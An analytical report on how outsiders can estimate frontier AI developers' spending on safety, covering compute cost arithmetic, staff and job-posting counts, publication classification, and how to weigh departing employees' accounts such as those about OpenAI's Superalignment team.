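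As a rough check, suppose OpenAI's stock of chips rose steadily from 400,000 to 1.7 million during 2025, averaging 1.05 million. Running all year, those chips would provide 9.2 billion chip-hours, which the reported $16bn would cover at about $1.74 an hour. If the real price was $2.50, $16bn would have bought only 6.4 billion chip-hours, about 30% fewer. Either the chip estimate would then be too high or the reported spending too low.

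For hardware that a developer owns or leases for years, the cost is the price of the equipment spread over its useful life, plus energy. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) gives figures for one such lease. Investors committed $34.5bn of debt to buy more than 1 GW of Google's AI chips. Anthropic leases the chips for five years from a company created for the purpose. Another $15.2bn of debt pays for data centres with 1.43 GW of capacity.

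Spread evenly over five years, the chips cost $6.9bn a year. Electricity for 1 GW running all year would cost about $0.7bn at an assumed $80 per megawatt-hour. The data centres cost $10.6bn per GW, or about $0.5bn a year over an assumed 20 years. Chips are therefore by far the largest cost, and the total depends heavily on a guess about how long they last. Over seven years instead of five, they would cost $4.9bn a year.

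Interest on the chip debt is an additional cost. The largest part of the debt, $24bn, carries 5.75% interest, or about $1.4bn a year once investors have lent the full amount. Epoch AI's spending breakdown excludes financing costs. If a developer lists the interest in a lease separately in its accounts, its compute can look cheaper than rented compute, because the hourly rental price already includes the owner's interest.

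Epoch AI describes its estimates of developers' compute as more tentative than its standard data work. It converts chips to H100 equivalents using their peak speed, which real workloads may not reach. It leaves out the chips Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for Microsoft's own customers. Including them might raise OpenAI's total by around 25%, with 50% as an upper bound.

### OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta

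Outsiders know a good deal about OpenAI's total spending, but only from scattered sources. *AI: Anthropic's $517B vs OpenAI's $750B Compute Race* (Parekh, 2026) still described its stock market listing as upcoming in September 2026. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* discusses reported accounts that show $34bn of costs and $13.07bn of revenue. Close to half of the costs went to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest compute supplier and one of its investors. Epoch AI cites testimony by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, that the company would spend $50bn on compute in 2026, triple the 2025 figure, which is consistent with the $16bn that the media reported for 2025.

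*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) compiles a series of OpenAI's compute spending from 2018 to 2025 and uses the company's own forecasts for later years. Any optimism in those forecasts would carry over into the paper's results, and into any estimate of safety spending based on the same forecasts.

Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, a listed company whose audited accounts also cover search, advertising and cloud computing. Epoch AI estimates that Google owned the equivalent of about 5 million H100s at the end of 2025, with perhaps 4 million in operation. Google has said that about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, which includes some use of DeepMind's models. DeepMind shares the other half with internal uses such as recommender systems. Epoch AI's best guess is that DeepMind's work and models use slightly under half of Google's total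 compute, but it can't tell whether DeepMind had more compute than OpenAI.

Meta's compute is hard to divide for the same reason. It owned the equivalent of 2.3 million H100s at the end of 2025, but many of them run the systems that select posts and advertisements for its social networks. Third-party estimates from mid-2025 split its compute about equally between those systems and frontier AI. Meta then moved towards frontier AI and started renting chips from other companies, so that split is probably out of date.

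xAI is part of SpaceX, which has been a public company since June 2026. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Anthropic's $750 Billion Compute Bill, SpaceX's AI Profit*, reported that SpaceX's AI business drove its first profit since listing. But some of that business is renting chips to a competitor. Anthropic has agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15bn a year, according to Epoch AI. Someone who estimated xAI's research budget from the size of its data centres would count Anthropic's compute as xAI's, and might count it again when adding up Anthropic's costs.

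Outsiders learn most from a stock market listing when the company does little besides AI. Anthropic's total spending is a close upper limit on what it spends developing and serving models, while Alphabet's total is almost useless for estimating what DeepMind spends.

### A worked range

The last two steps of the calculation fit into one formula:

Safety spending = safety staff × loaded cost + safety share of R&D compute × R&D compute cost

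The loaded cost must exclude the compute that staff use, or the formula would count that compute twice. The inputs below are assumptions for an illustrative developer. The $5bn is somewhat more than Epoch AI's R&D compute figure for Anthropic in 2025, and the 6% is Anthropic's own estimate for a week in July 2026.

| | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Safety staff | 150 | 300 |
| Loaded cost per person | $1m | $2m |
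| Staff cost | $0.15bn | $0.6bn |
| R&D compute | $5bn | $5bn |
| Safety share of R&D compute | 2% | 6% |
| Safety compute | $0.1bn | $0.3bn |
| Total | $0.25bn | $0.9bn |

The high estimate is 3.6 times the low one. Staff cost accounts for $0.45bn of the $0.65bn difference and compute for the other $0.2bn. Moving either the number of staff or the cost per person from its low to its high value, with the other at its midpoint, adds $0.225bn. The safety share of compute matters only slightly less.

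The range assumes that the outsider knows R&D compute spending exactly, so a more precise filing would not narrow it. The remaining uncertainty lies in inputs that financial statements don't normally contain. Better accounts can still make the estimate more accurate by correcting the $5bn figure.

That correction matters for Anthropic, which may have spent as much as that on R&D compute in the third quarter of 2026 alone. As spending on R&D compute grows, the guessed share that goes to safety research adds more uncertainty, and above about $5.6bn a year it becomes the largest single source. At $15bn, with the same staff, the estimate runs from $0.45bn to $1.5bn, and the share accounts for more than half of that range. Knowing whether safety research uses 2% or 6% of the compute would then narrow the estimate more than a perfect list of the safety staff would.

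The formula also leaves out safeguard classifiers, misuse and policy teams, and grants to outside researchers.

### Stock, credits and prepayments

Stock-based pay is easy to miss because companies often highlight profits that exclude it. Anthropic's adjusted operating margin of 15% in the third quarter implies a profit of about $2.5bn, but it actually made an operating loss of about $0.6bn. Of the $3.1bn difference, $2bn was a non-cash charge for matching employees' donations. The remaining $1.1bn or so must be mostly stock-based pay, which an estimate of staff costs based on the adjusted figures would leave out.

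When stock is included, an employee's loaded cost depends on when the shares are valued and when the expense is recorded. Under accounting rules, companies generally value shares on the day they grant them. If the share price then rises tenfold, an employee may hold $10m of stock that the company recorded as $1m of pay, and replacing that employee could cost much more than the recorded expense. Some private companies also grant shares that employees receive only if the company goes public, which can put several years of pay into the accounts at once.

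Some of the $2bn for donations could count as safety investment if it went to charities that work on AI safety, but only a list of the recipients would show how much.

Cloud credits make a developer's budget harder to reconstruct when the supplier is also an investor. Forlini reports that Amazon, Google and Microsoft are all suppliers, investors and customers of Anthropic. If a cloud company makes part of its investment in credits instead of cash, a budget based on cash payments will miss the compute those credits buy. The supplier may also charge the developer less than it would charge a customer it had no stake in, because it gains from the developer's success.

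A developer that prepays $1bn in December for next year's chips spends the cash this year but uses the compute next year. Cash figures and expenses can therefore differ. In the first nine months of 2026, Anthropic made an operating loss of $1.3bn, but Sacra reports that its operations brought in $6.6bn of cash.

The price of a chip-hour can vary within one company. In the third quarter, Anthropic bought $5bn of compute through short-term deals that cost significantly more than its long-term ones. If the short-term deals cost twice as much per chip-hour and safety researchers used only the cheaper chips, multiplying the total compute bill by safety's share of chip-hours would overstate the cost of safety compute by about a third.

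### Run rates

A run rate extrapolates recent revenue or spending to a full year. For a fast-growing company, it can be about twice the actual annual figure. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) defines the term correctly but also states that Anthropic "grew its revenue from $1 billion to $9 billion in 2025". Those figures are run rates, and Anthropic's actual 2025 revenue was about $4.5bn. A safety budget of $0.3bn would have been 6.7% of that revenue but 3.3% of the $9bn run rate.

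An annualised compute figure can also overstate what a growing company spent over the past year. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, by Josh You, puts the company's annualised spending at close to $40bn in the third quarter of 2026. The previous four quarters add up to about $21bn, using Epoch AI's 2025 budget to fill in the first. Multiplying the annualised figure by a safety share gives what Anthropic would spend on safety compute in a year if nothing changed, which is nearly double what it spent over the previous 12 months.

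## Staff profiles, job advertisements and publication counts

Financial statements don't show how many people work on safety, so anyone estimating what those people cost has to find the number elsewhere. Outsiders can look at employees' profiles on professional networks, job advertisements and the names on research papers. None of these is written to report safety investment, so outsiders have to decide which people, jobs and papers to count.

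### Searching profiles for job titles

A profile count usually starts on LinkedIn. The counter searches for everyone who names the developer as their current employer, then picks out titles with words such as "safety", "alignment" (making models do what their developers intend), "interpretability" (studying what happens inside a model) or "red team" (attacking a model to find its weaknesses). A careful counter reads each profile to remove mistakes, then divides the result by the company's total staff. Several things can go wrong:

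- Vague titles make the count too low. OpenAI and Anthropic call many researchers and engineers "member of technical staff", whatever they work on. An engineer who builds safeguards inside a product team may never use the word "safety".
- Broad titles make it too high. "Trust and safety" staff may spend their time on payment fraud, and a data centre's "safety manager" may be there to prevent workplace accidents.
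- Old profiles can push the count either way. Suppose a safety team has 100 members, 40 of whom joined in the past six months, while 10 other people left. If half of each group haven't updated their profiles, the search misses 20 current members and includes 5 former ones, for a total of 85. A growing team therefore looks too small, and a team that has just lost many people can look too large.
- Missing profiles lower the count, but not always the share. The invented lab in the first section had 150 safety researchers among 4,000 staff, or 3.75%. If a fifth of all staff keep no profile, the search finds 120 safety researchers among 3,200 profiles, which is still 3.75%. Dividing the 120 by the official headcount of 4,000 would give 3%.

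### Olson's estimate

In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, a Bloomberg column of 18 March, Parmy Olson (2026) used a rough staffing estimate to argue that the people making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight. According to Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, a summary on a news-curation site, Olson counted about 373 people working full-time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. That is about 3.4% of the four companies' combined staff of more than 11,000.

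According to Mentat, the counting method is undisclosed and "safety role" is undefined. Readers therefore can't tell whether the figure of 373 came from staff profiles, the companies or another source, or whether it includes misuse and policy staff.

The summary also lists about 200 safety staff at OpenAI and two or three at xAI, but does not make clear whether these figures are Olson's. If they belong to the same count, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have about 170 between them. There would then be very large differences between companies that the average does not show. Overlooking one person at xAI would also change its count by a third or a half.

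Mentat adds that, three days after the column, news reports said OpenAI planned to nearly double its headcount in 2026. If its safety staff stayed at 200, their share of the workforce would nearly halve.

### How small errors distort a small share

A search that is right most of the time can still get a low share badly wrong. Suppose a developer has 2,000 staff, of whom 100, or 5%, do safety work. A search catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else:

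- It finds 80 of the 100 safety staff.
- It wrongly flags 95 of the other 1,900.
- It reports 175 people, or 8.75%.

More than half of the people the search flags don't work on safety. False alarms outnumber misses because other staff outnumber safety staff by 19 to 1. With these error rates, the search overstates the share of safety staff when the true share is below 20% and understates it when the true share is above 20%.

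A counter who knows the error rates can correct the result:

True share = (reported share − false-alarm rate) ÷ (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

In the example, that is 3.75% divided by 75%, which gives the true 5%. The counter can estimate the two rates by investigating a random sample of staff more thoroughly, but the correction is sensitive to errors in those estimates. Assuming a false-alarm rate of 4% would give an estimated share of 6.25%, and assuming 6% would give 3.7%.

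Olson's 3.4% can't have come from a search with a 5% false-alarm rate, because that search would flag about 5% of employees even at a company with no safety staff. With a 1% false-alarm rate, the true share would be about 3.0% if the search found 80% of safety staff, and 4.9% if it missed half of them because their titles were vague.

### Classifying job advertisements

Anyone can copy the open posts from developers' public careers pages, sort them by function and calculate each function's share. Denain and Hutcheson (2026) did this in early March 2026 for developers including OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* Over the previous year, sales and related posts had grown from 17% to 31% of the total at Anthropic and from 18% to 28% at OpenAI. Research made up 12% of open posts at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI, but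 Denain and Hutcheson gave no figure for safety.

When sales jobs make up a larger share of advertisements, every other department's share falls. A department with 10% of Anthropic's advertisements a year earlier would have fallen to 8.3% even if its share of non-sales posts had stayed the same.

The newsletter article *Three AI Labs, 708 Open Roles, And a Glimpse of the Future* used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to sort open roles at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Its safety category covers AI safety, trust and safety, and security engineering, but the article counts alignment and interpretability as research. The category therefore includes people who protect the company's computers and leaves out many of the researchers most readers would think of first as safety staff.

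The author found the most open safety posts at Anthropic. OpenAI's were for traditional security, and its alignment team was not hiring publicly. This is weak evidence about the size of that team, because a fully staffed team has no reason to advertise. OpenAI also advertised only seven research posts across ten named teams, and the author recognises the same problem with that count. The author thought it most likely that OpenAI had moved on from research to products, but the teams might have been full or OpenAI might have been recruiting privately.

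As Denain and Hutcheson point out, one advertisement may lead to one hire, ten or none. Unfilled posts make a team's growth look too large, and so does turnover. A team of 100 that loses 20 people a year has to hire 20 to stay the same size, while a team of 40 that loses nobody and hires 20 grows by half. Both might place 20 advertisements, and an outsider can't tell which one grew without knowing how many people left.

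Unlike profiles, job advertisements usually describe the work, so a reader can often tell whether a "safety engineer" will test models for dangerous abilities or investigate fraudulent accounts. Employers in California must also include a pay range, a starting point for estimating loaded cost.

### Counting the authors of safety papers

Author lists can identify safety researchers whose job titles don't show that they work on safety. To compile a count, a researcher collects a developer's safety papers from the past year or two, lists every author who gives the developer as an affiliation, and removes duplicates. The list will miss people who test models or run safeguards without publishing. It will also include interns, people who have since left, and engineers who helped with one paper and then returned to other work. The total is therefore a count of contributors and can't be read as the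 number of full-time safety staff.

Anyone counting papers also needs a rule for those with authors from several institutions. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) assigned a paper to a company if it appeared on the company's website or if the first author listed the company as an affiliation. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) divided the credit among authors, so if two of a paper's four authors work at OpenAI, OpenAI gets half a paper. This avoids crediting a company with all of a joint paper or none of it, but it assumes that every author did the same amount of work.

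Researchers can use two incomplete lists of safety staff to estimate the total, including people on neither list, with a method ecologists use to count animals. Suppose a profile search finds 120 safety staff and the author lists contain 80, with 48 people on both. The search found 48 of the 80 authors, or 60%. If it also found 60% of all safety staff, the total is 200. The real number is probably higher, because people who publish are also more likely to keep a detailed profile, so the search would find less than 60% of the rest. People wrongly identified as safety staff in the search would make the estimate too high.

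### Classifying research by topic

Two counts of conference papers show how much the measured share of safety research depends on the definition of safety. Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences and found that safety grew from 0.5% of papers in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025. *Brainrot* (2026), which draws on several of the same conferences, puts safety at about 12% of some 18,000 papers in 2025, up from 9% in 2022.

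Silva counted work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems as safety, classed discrimination and privacy as ethics, and put robustness in a separate class. Silva calls these definitions the study's main design decision. *Brainrot* defines safety more broadly, to include deskilling and addiction. The two counts differ by a factor of two for 2025, but both show a rise.

Conference papers provide little information about any one developer, since universities write many of them. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) also suggests that industry is moving away from conferences towards cheaper and quicker ways of publishing. Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* (2024) reported that OpenAI did not appear as a major contributor in a Georgetown University count of safety papers. Counts for particular companies usually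 need to include what those companies publish on their own websites.

The January 2026 analysis *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* estimated safety's share of publications at three developers, using 59 OpenAI blog posts (2016 to 2025), 86 Anthropic posts (2021 to 2025) and 233 Google DeepMind papers (from 2023 on). Google's Gemini model gave each title a probability of being about safety, capabilities or something else. The author rounded the safety probability to a yes or no and fitted a trend for each company. Safety's share fell markedly at Anthropic, rose at OpenAI and rose slightly at Google DeepMind.

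The author considered this measurement accurate but doubted its connection to the real question. It counted blog posts and indexed papers equally, and OpenAI seemed to have a higher bar for blog posts than Anthropic. The author thought Google DeepMind's share was the closest of the three to how researchers spend their time, and would have preferred to count preprints, perhaps weighted by the number of authors. Anthropic's decline might mean only that the people working on products such as Claude Code had started to publish more.

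Even so, the author concluded that Anthropic's reputation as the safety company came mostly from its work around 2023. The data are too weak to support that conclusion. A reader pointed out that many of Anthropic's safety posts appear only on a separate alignment website, which the analysis missed, and the author agreed that a second version should add them. If Anthropic has gradually moved its safety posts to that site, the share of posts about safety on its main site would fall even if its researchers were publishing more about safety.

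The samples are also small. Anthropic's 86 posts average about 17 a year, and if half of its work were about safety, chance alone would typically move the yearly share by about 12 percentage points. Rounding the model's probabilities adds another error. If ten posts each have a 45% probability of being about safety, none is counted as safety work, although the probabilities imply that four or five of them are about safety.

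### Research that companies don't publish

Delaney and colleagues give several reasons why a company might keep safety research to itself: rivals could use it to improve their products, attackers could learn how to get round a safeguard, and writing a paper takes time. These reasons apply less to interpretability, which is fairly harmless to publish, than to some work on robustness to attacks. In the September 2024 version of their study, interpretability made up 28% of the 61 safety papers they found and robustness 13%, but the gap in effort between the two may be smaller. Another 34% were about improving how models learn from human feedback. Much of that work is dual-purpose, and a stricter count that excluded it could have up to a third fewer papers.

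When companies withhold safety research, publication counts understate how much of it they do. Safety's share of their publications may not be too low, though, because they also withhold capabilities research. One commenter on the January analysis argued that developers rarely publish research that improves their best models, though many still publish commercially useful safety work. Suppose a lab completes 10 safety projects and 90 capabilities projects, and publishes 8 of the safety projects and 18 of the capabilities projects. Safety is 10% of its projects but 31% of its publications. If the lab published only 9 of the capabilities projects, safety's share of publications would rise to 47%, even though the lab was doing the same work.

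This may help to explain why Strauss and colleagues found that safety and reliability made up 16% of the generative AI papers from five large companies but only 12% of those from six universities. Universities have less reason to hide their capabilities research. Strauss and colleagues also found that Google DeepMind's public output fell steeply between 2023 and 2024, possibly because the company was holding back papers for competitive reasons.

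Google DeepMind's safety share also has an error in the opposite direction. The commenter noted that the company does much more scientific research than the other two developers and can publish it freely. Those papers lower safety's share of its publications, even though they compete very little with safety papers on its main models.

### Following one company over time

These data are most useful for tracking change within one company under a fixed method, because errors that stay the same distort a comparison less than a single estimate. With the error rates used earlier, a rise in the true share of safety staff from 5% to 10% would be measured as a rise from 8.75% to 12.5%. Both estimates are too high, but the direction is right and the measured change is three-quarters of the true change.

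Anyone repeating a count has to use the same search terms, sources and classifier. A newer language model may define safety differently, so a researcher who switches models should also reclassify the old titles with the new one. This requires saved copies of the pages, because companies take down advertisements and employees overwrite their profiles.

A fixed method can still fail if the company changes what it makes public, as Anthropic's separate alignment website shows. Companies also rename teams and merge them into product groups. If the number of staff with safety job titles suddenly drops, whoever is counting should look up the same people by name to see whether they have left or are doing the same work under a new title.

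## Accounts from departing employees and whistleblowers

Counts of staff and papers can't show whether a safety team got the computing power it needed. Members of the team know more about that, and some of them talk to journalists or post publicly when they leave. The best-known accounts concern OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control future AI systems much smarter than people.

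### OpenAI's promise

OpenAI announced the team on 5 July 2023. The company's commitment, in OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), was "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Besides the limit to compute already secured, three details affect whether OpenAI kept its word:

- The compute was for the problem of aligning superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), and OpenAI expected many teams to contribute. Other teams' work on that problem could therefore count towards the 20%.
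- OpenAI described the new team's work as an addition to what it already did to make products such as ChatGPT safe. Compute for ChatGPT's safeguards therefore shouldn't count.
- The announcement gave no schedule. OpenAI could have spread the compute evenly or left most of it to the fourth year.

The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, wrote the announcement, so they share responsibility for its vagueness. Leike seemed pleased with the offer at the time. AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating 'Superintelligent' AI* (2023) quotes his tweet that "20% of compute is not a small amount".

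### What the team received

Leike resigned ten months later. In posts on X that CNN (2024) quoted, he wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". He didn't say how much compute the team had.

Four days after those posts, Fortune published a fuller account, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024). About half a dozen people familiar with the team's work said the team never got close to 20% of the compute that OpenAI had secured by July 2023. They said its compute came from OpenAI's ordinary compute budget, which the company reviewed every quarter. Between reviews, researchers could ask for extra "flex" compute, but the sources said OpenAI's leaders routinely refused the team's requests. According to them, Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, told the team of the refusals, and Mira Murati,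 the chief technology officer, took part in the decisions.

One source said OpenAI never made clear how to calculate the 20%. The team didn't know whether it meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% in each, or perhaps 1% or 2% in each of the first three years and most of the compute in the fourth. Under the last interpretation, a team with very little compute after ten months could still have been on schedule. But OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, with more than three of the four years left.

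In April 2026 The New Yorker reported that the team's actual share was 1% to 2%. Kahn's source had mentioned the same numbers two years earlier, but only as an example of a possible schedule, so that remark does not support the magazine's figure. The 20% and 1% to 2% figures may be compatible if they are shares of different totals over different periods.

OpenAI's leaders have replied several times without saying how much compute the team used. Altman answered Leike's posts by agreeing that "we have a lot more to do". Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, then wrote that the company would focus more on testing the models it was developing than on theories about future ones. OpenAI told CNN that it was moving the team's members into other research groups and that this would help it reach the same goals. It did not respond to Kahn.

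After the senators' letter in July 2024, Altman wrote on X that OpenAI was committed to giving at least 20% of its computing resources to safety efforts "across the entire company". Unlike the 2023 promise, this one doesn't restrict the compute to research on superintelligence. OpenAI could meet it largely with safeguard classifiers and product testing, which it had treated as separate work in the 2023 announcement.

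At the 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, board member Zico Kolter said that other teams were doing some of the research of the safety teams OpenAI had dissolved, according to *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle over OpenAI* (2026). That could be true whether those teams use a lot of compute or very little.

### Testing the accounts

Tests of how much weight an insider's account deserves are easier to judge when applied to specific claims. One such claim comes from Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI from 2022 until April 2024. He estimated that about 30 staff had been working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most economically valuable work, and said that only about 16 were left by August 2024 (Goldman, 2024, *Exodus at OpenAI*).

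An account of a team's computing budget is stronger evidence if the source knew the amount than if the source knew only that managers had refused a request. A team with 20% of the chips could ask for 25% and be turned down. Kahn's sources went further and said that the team's whole budget was far below 20%. Team members may have known their own budget and had only a rough idea of the company's total, but that would be enough to support the claim. If a team has 500 chips, its share is below 20% as long as the company has more than 2,500. To say that the share is 1% to 2%, someone would have to know that the company has between 25,000 and 50,000.

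Kokotajlo could count colleagues he had worked with, but many of them resigned after he left, so he probably learned of their departures from friends or public announcements.

Leike's remark about struggling for compute is too vague to be proved wrong, since it would be true even of a team that received its full 20% and needed 30%. Kahn's sources gave OpenAI more specific claims to dispute by naming the executives involved and describing how the budget worked, but they set only an upper limit on the team's share.

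Kokotajlo gave two numbers that others could dispute. They imply that 14 out of 30 AGI safety staff, or 47%, had left, but that share depends on whom he counted. If he overlooked 20 people who did similar work and stayed, the true share would be 14 out of 50, or 28%.

These press reports may not be independent. Quartz also reported that the team had not received its compute, but it took this from Fortune, so counting both articles as evidence counts the same people twice. TechCrunch had its own source on the team, who said that OpenAI often denied requests for compute. Because the sources are anonymous, readers can't tell whether that person also spoke to Fortune, or whether The New Yorker's sources overlap with both.

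Even six separate people may have got their information from the same meeting. The team still had about 25 members when OpenAI dissolved it, and they presumably talked to each other. But Kahn's sources disagreed on one point, which suggests they weren't repeating an agreed story. Five said the problems worsened after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to dismiss Altman and Altman returned within days, while another said the shortage had existed from the start.

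Kokotajlo is a single source, but other evidence supports much of his estimate. Goldman names ten people who had left, including Leike and Sutskever. If Kokotajlo counted himself among the original 30, he and those ten account for 11 of the 14 departures.

People who speak against their own financial interests are probably sincere, though they can still be mistaken. Kahn's sources said they feared losing their jobs or their shares in the company. Kokotajlo gave up his equity when he left, according to *Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resign from OpenAI* (2024), a post that collected statements about the departures.

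An admission that weakens the speaker's own argument is more useful. Kokotajlo told Goldman that some members of the Superalignment team had moved to other teams where they could do similar work. This makes OpenAI look better, and he had no obvious reason to invent it.

OpenAI's announcement shows what the company promised, and OpenAI confirmed that it had dissolved the team. Outsiders would need the quarterly compute budgets to check what share of compute the team received, but OpenAI has not published them.

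The closest comparison for Kokotajlo's count is Kolter's statement at the 2026 trial that about 200 people worked on safety at OpenAI. Kolter's total included staff who wrote rules for models' behaviour, built safeguards and investigated misuse. The two figures are almost two years apart and cover different groups, so both could be right.

Kahn asked OpenAI, McGrew and Murati for comment and got no response, which adds only slightly to the case against the company. OpenAI did answer Goldman a day after publication, saying it was proud of its safety record and welcomed debate, but Goldman reported no objection to Kokotajlo's numbers. This is somewhat stronger evidence than the lack of response to Kahn, because OpenAI had read the claim and chosen what to say about it.

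Kahn's report is therefore good evidence that the team, while it existed, received much less than a fifth of the compute OpenAI had in July 2023. It is weaker evidence that OpenAI broke its promise, since the promise had no schedule and other teams' work could count toward it. Kokotajlo's estimate is good evidence that many specialists left, but it doesn't show how much OpenAI was spending on safety.

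### Pressure to keep quiet

Until May 2024, OpenAI required departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company. Kelsey Piper, a journalist at Vox who saw the document, said that it lasted for life and that even admitting it existed was a violation. According to Kahn, OpenAI could take back the equity of anyone who broke the agreement, and employees had been told they would also lose their equity if they refused to sign.

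When Piper reported this, Altman said he had not known about the equity provision and that OpenAI had never used it. Later that month the company told former employees it was releasing them from the non-disparagement terms. But the threat could have kept people quiet even if OpenAI never carried it out, so the lack of public complaints from former staff before May 2024 is poor evidence that they thought safety work had enough resources.

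Current employees also risk losing their jobs. In autumn 2026 OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, three members of its safety team. Forlini (2026) reported in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to investigate independently. In a joint letter, the three wrote that communications about their firing were making colleagues afraid to speak up.

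Korbak said OpenAI told him it fired him over how he communicated with METR. Wang said the company accused her of opening an executive's email with access it had given her for recruiting. OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and did not link the firings to METR or Hugging Face. In a public statement quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers* (2026), the company said a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information.

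Outsiders can't tell who is right. Even if OpenAI had good reasons, other employees may now be more reluctant to talk, because they can't be sure which conversations would get them fired. If complaints about safety resources become rarer after October 2026, either fear or better funding could explain the change.

### Reasons accounts can exaggerate

People who lose an argument at work may remember the resources they were refused better than those they received. Some also join competitors. Leike moved to Anthropic the same month he criticised OpenAI, and John Schulman, another OpenAI safety leader, went there in August 2024, according to *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly* (2025). Such a move gives a researcher an interest in the rival looking better, but it doesn't show that the criticism was false, because a researcher who thinks OpenAI neglects safety has a good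 reason to choose a rival with a more cautious reputation.

Competitors can also choose which insiders the public hears from. Musk owns a competing AI developer, and at the 2026 trial his lawyers called Rosie Campbell, a former member of an OpenAI team that studied the risks of AGI, according to the local California news site Piedmont Exedra. Her testimony may have been entirely accurate, but his lawyers had no reason to call a former employee who thought OpenAI's safety work was well funded.

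Two people could describe a safety budget accurately and disagree about whether it was adequate because they hold different beliefs about AI. Someone who expects AGI within a few years may think it reckless to devote only 5% of compute to safety. Goldman notes that other prominent researchers, including Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun, thought such fears overblown, and they might consider the same 5% wasteful.

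Seeing only one team can mislead even a careful observer. If managers refuse eight of a safety team's ten requests for extra compute, but also refuse eight of every ten requests from the teams that make models more capable, the company is short of chips and may be treating safety no worse than other work. Kahn's sources said the Superalignment team's requests were refused but didn't compare this with how other teams were treated. The missing comparison weakens any claim that OpenAI singled out safety for cuts, but not the sources' claim about the 20%, because that was a promise of a particular amount.

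### Resignations that say little about resources

Many well-known resignation statements contain no information about safety investment. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic on 8 September 2026 with a series of posts accusing it and OpenAI, his previous employer, of gambling with people's lives. The first post had 169 million views within five days, according to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), a personal blog post. Coxon worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model, not on a safety team.

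Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that Coxon had been at Anthropic for four months and left two months before his shares would have vested, though he still held equity in OpenAI. He told her that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he worried that the race would force companies to cut corners in future. Reading his posts as evidence of an underfunded safety team would add a claim he didn't make.

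Some current Anthropic employees supported Coxon. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science work, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. His reply strongly confirms that senior staff at Anthropic take the danger seriously, but it was about the risk, not the safety budget.

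David Robinson, who said he had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports for major launches, resigned and wrote in The Atlantic that the company's culture was broken, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). He objected to OpenAI's practice of releasing models and fixing problems as they appear, which he said guarantees periodic failures. More staff or chips might not address that objection.

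### How often employee tips prove right

Researchers have studied insider reports of fraud for much longer than insider reports about AI safety. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales examined 216 cases of alleged fraud at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees revealed 17% of the cases, more than auditors or the Securities and Exchange Commission did. In *Occupational Fraud 2024*, the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners found that tips exposed 43% of the frauds in its sample, and that more than half of those tips came from employees.

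These figures show that employees often know about real wrongdoing, but not how often their tips are right. Both samples include only cases that investigators or courts took seriously, so they leave out most mistaken reports. Suppose 50 companies are committing fraud and employees report 20 of them, while employees at 30 honest companies report fraud by mistake. Tips then expose 40% of the frauds, but 60% of the tips are wrong.

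Records from companies' internal hotlines come closer to showing how often employees' claims are true. NAVEX, which runs such hotlines, reported that the typical company confirmed about 45% of the reports it investigated in 2023. This figure doesn't measure how often employees told the truth, because the company investigates itself and may lack the evidence to confirm a true report. Many of the reports also concern disputes between colleagues, which have little in common with a claim about a compute budget.

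In *Throw Out Your Assumptions About Whistleblowing* (2020), Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch used NAVEX's data to show that managers were almost 50% more likely to confirm second-hand reports than first-hand ones, possibly because people who report their own experience are more likely to have a personal grievance. This is a reason not to dismiss an account just because the source heard about a problem from someone else.

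No hotline investigator has determined what the Superalignment team received. The fraud research gives some reason to take insiders' complaints seriously, but it can't be used to estimate the probability that Kahn's sources were right.

### Employees who leave satisfied

Departing staff who think their team had enough resources seldom say so publicly. Suppose 100 safety staff leave a company and 20 of them thought their work was underfunded. If half of those critics speak publicly but only 5% of the others do, there will be 10 critical accounts and 4 favourable ones. About 70% of the public accounts would then be critical, although only 20% of the people who left were. If exit agreements kept nine of the ten critics from speaking, four of the five remaining accounts would be favourable. An outsider who counts statements can't correct for these differences in willingness to speak, or for the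 effect of exit agreements, without knowing how many people kept quiet.

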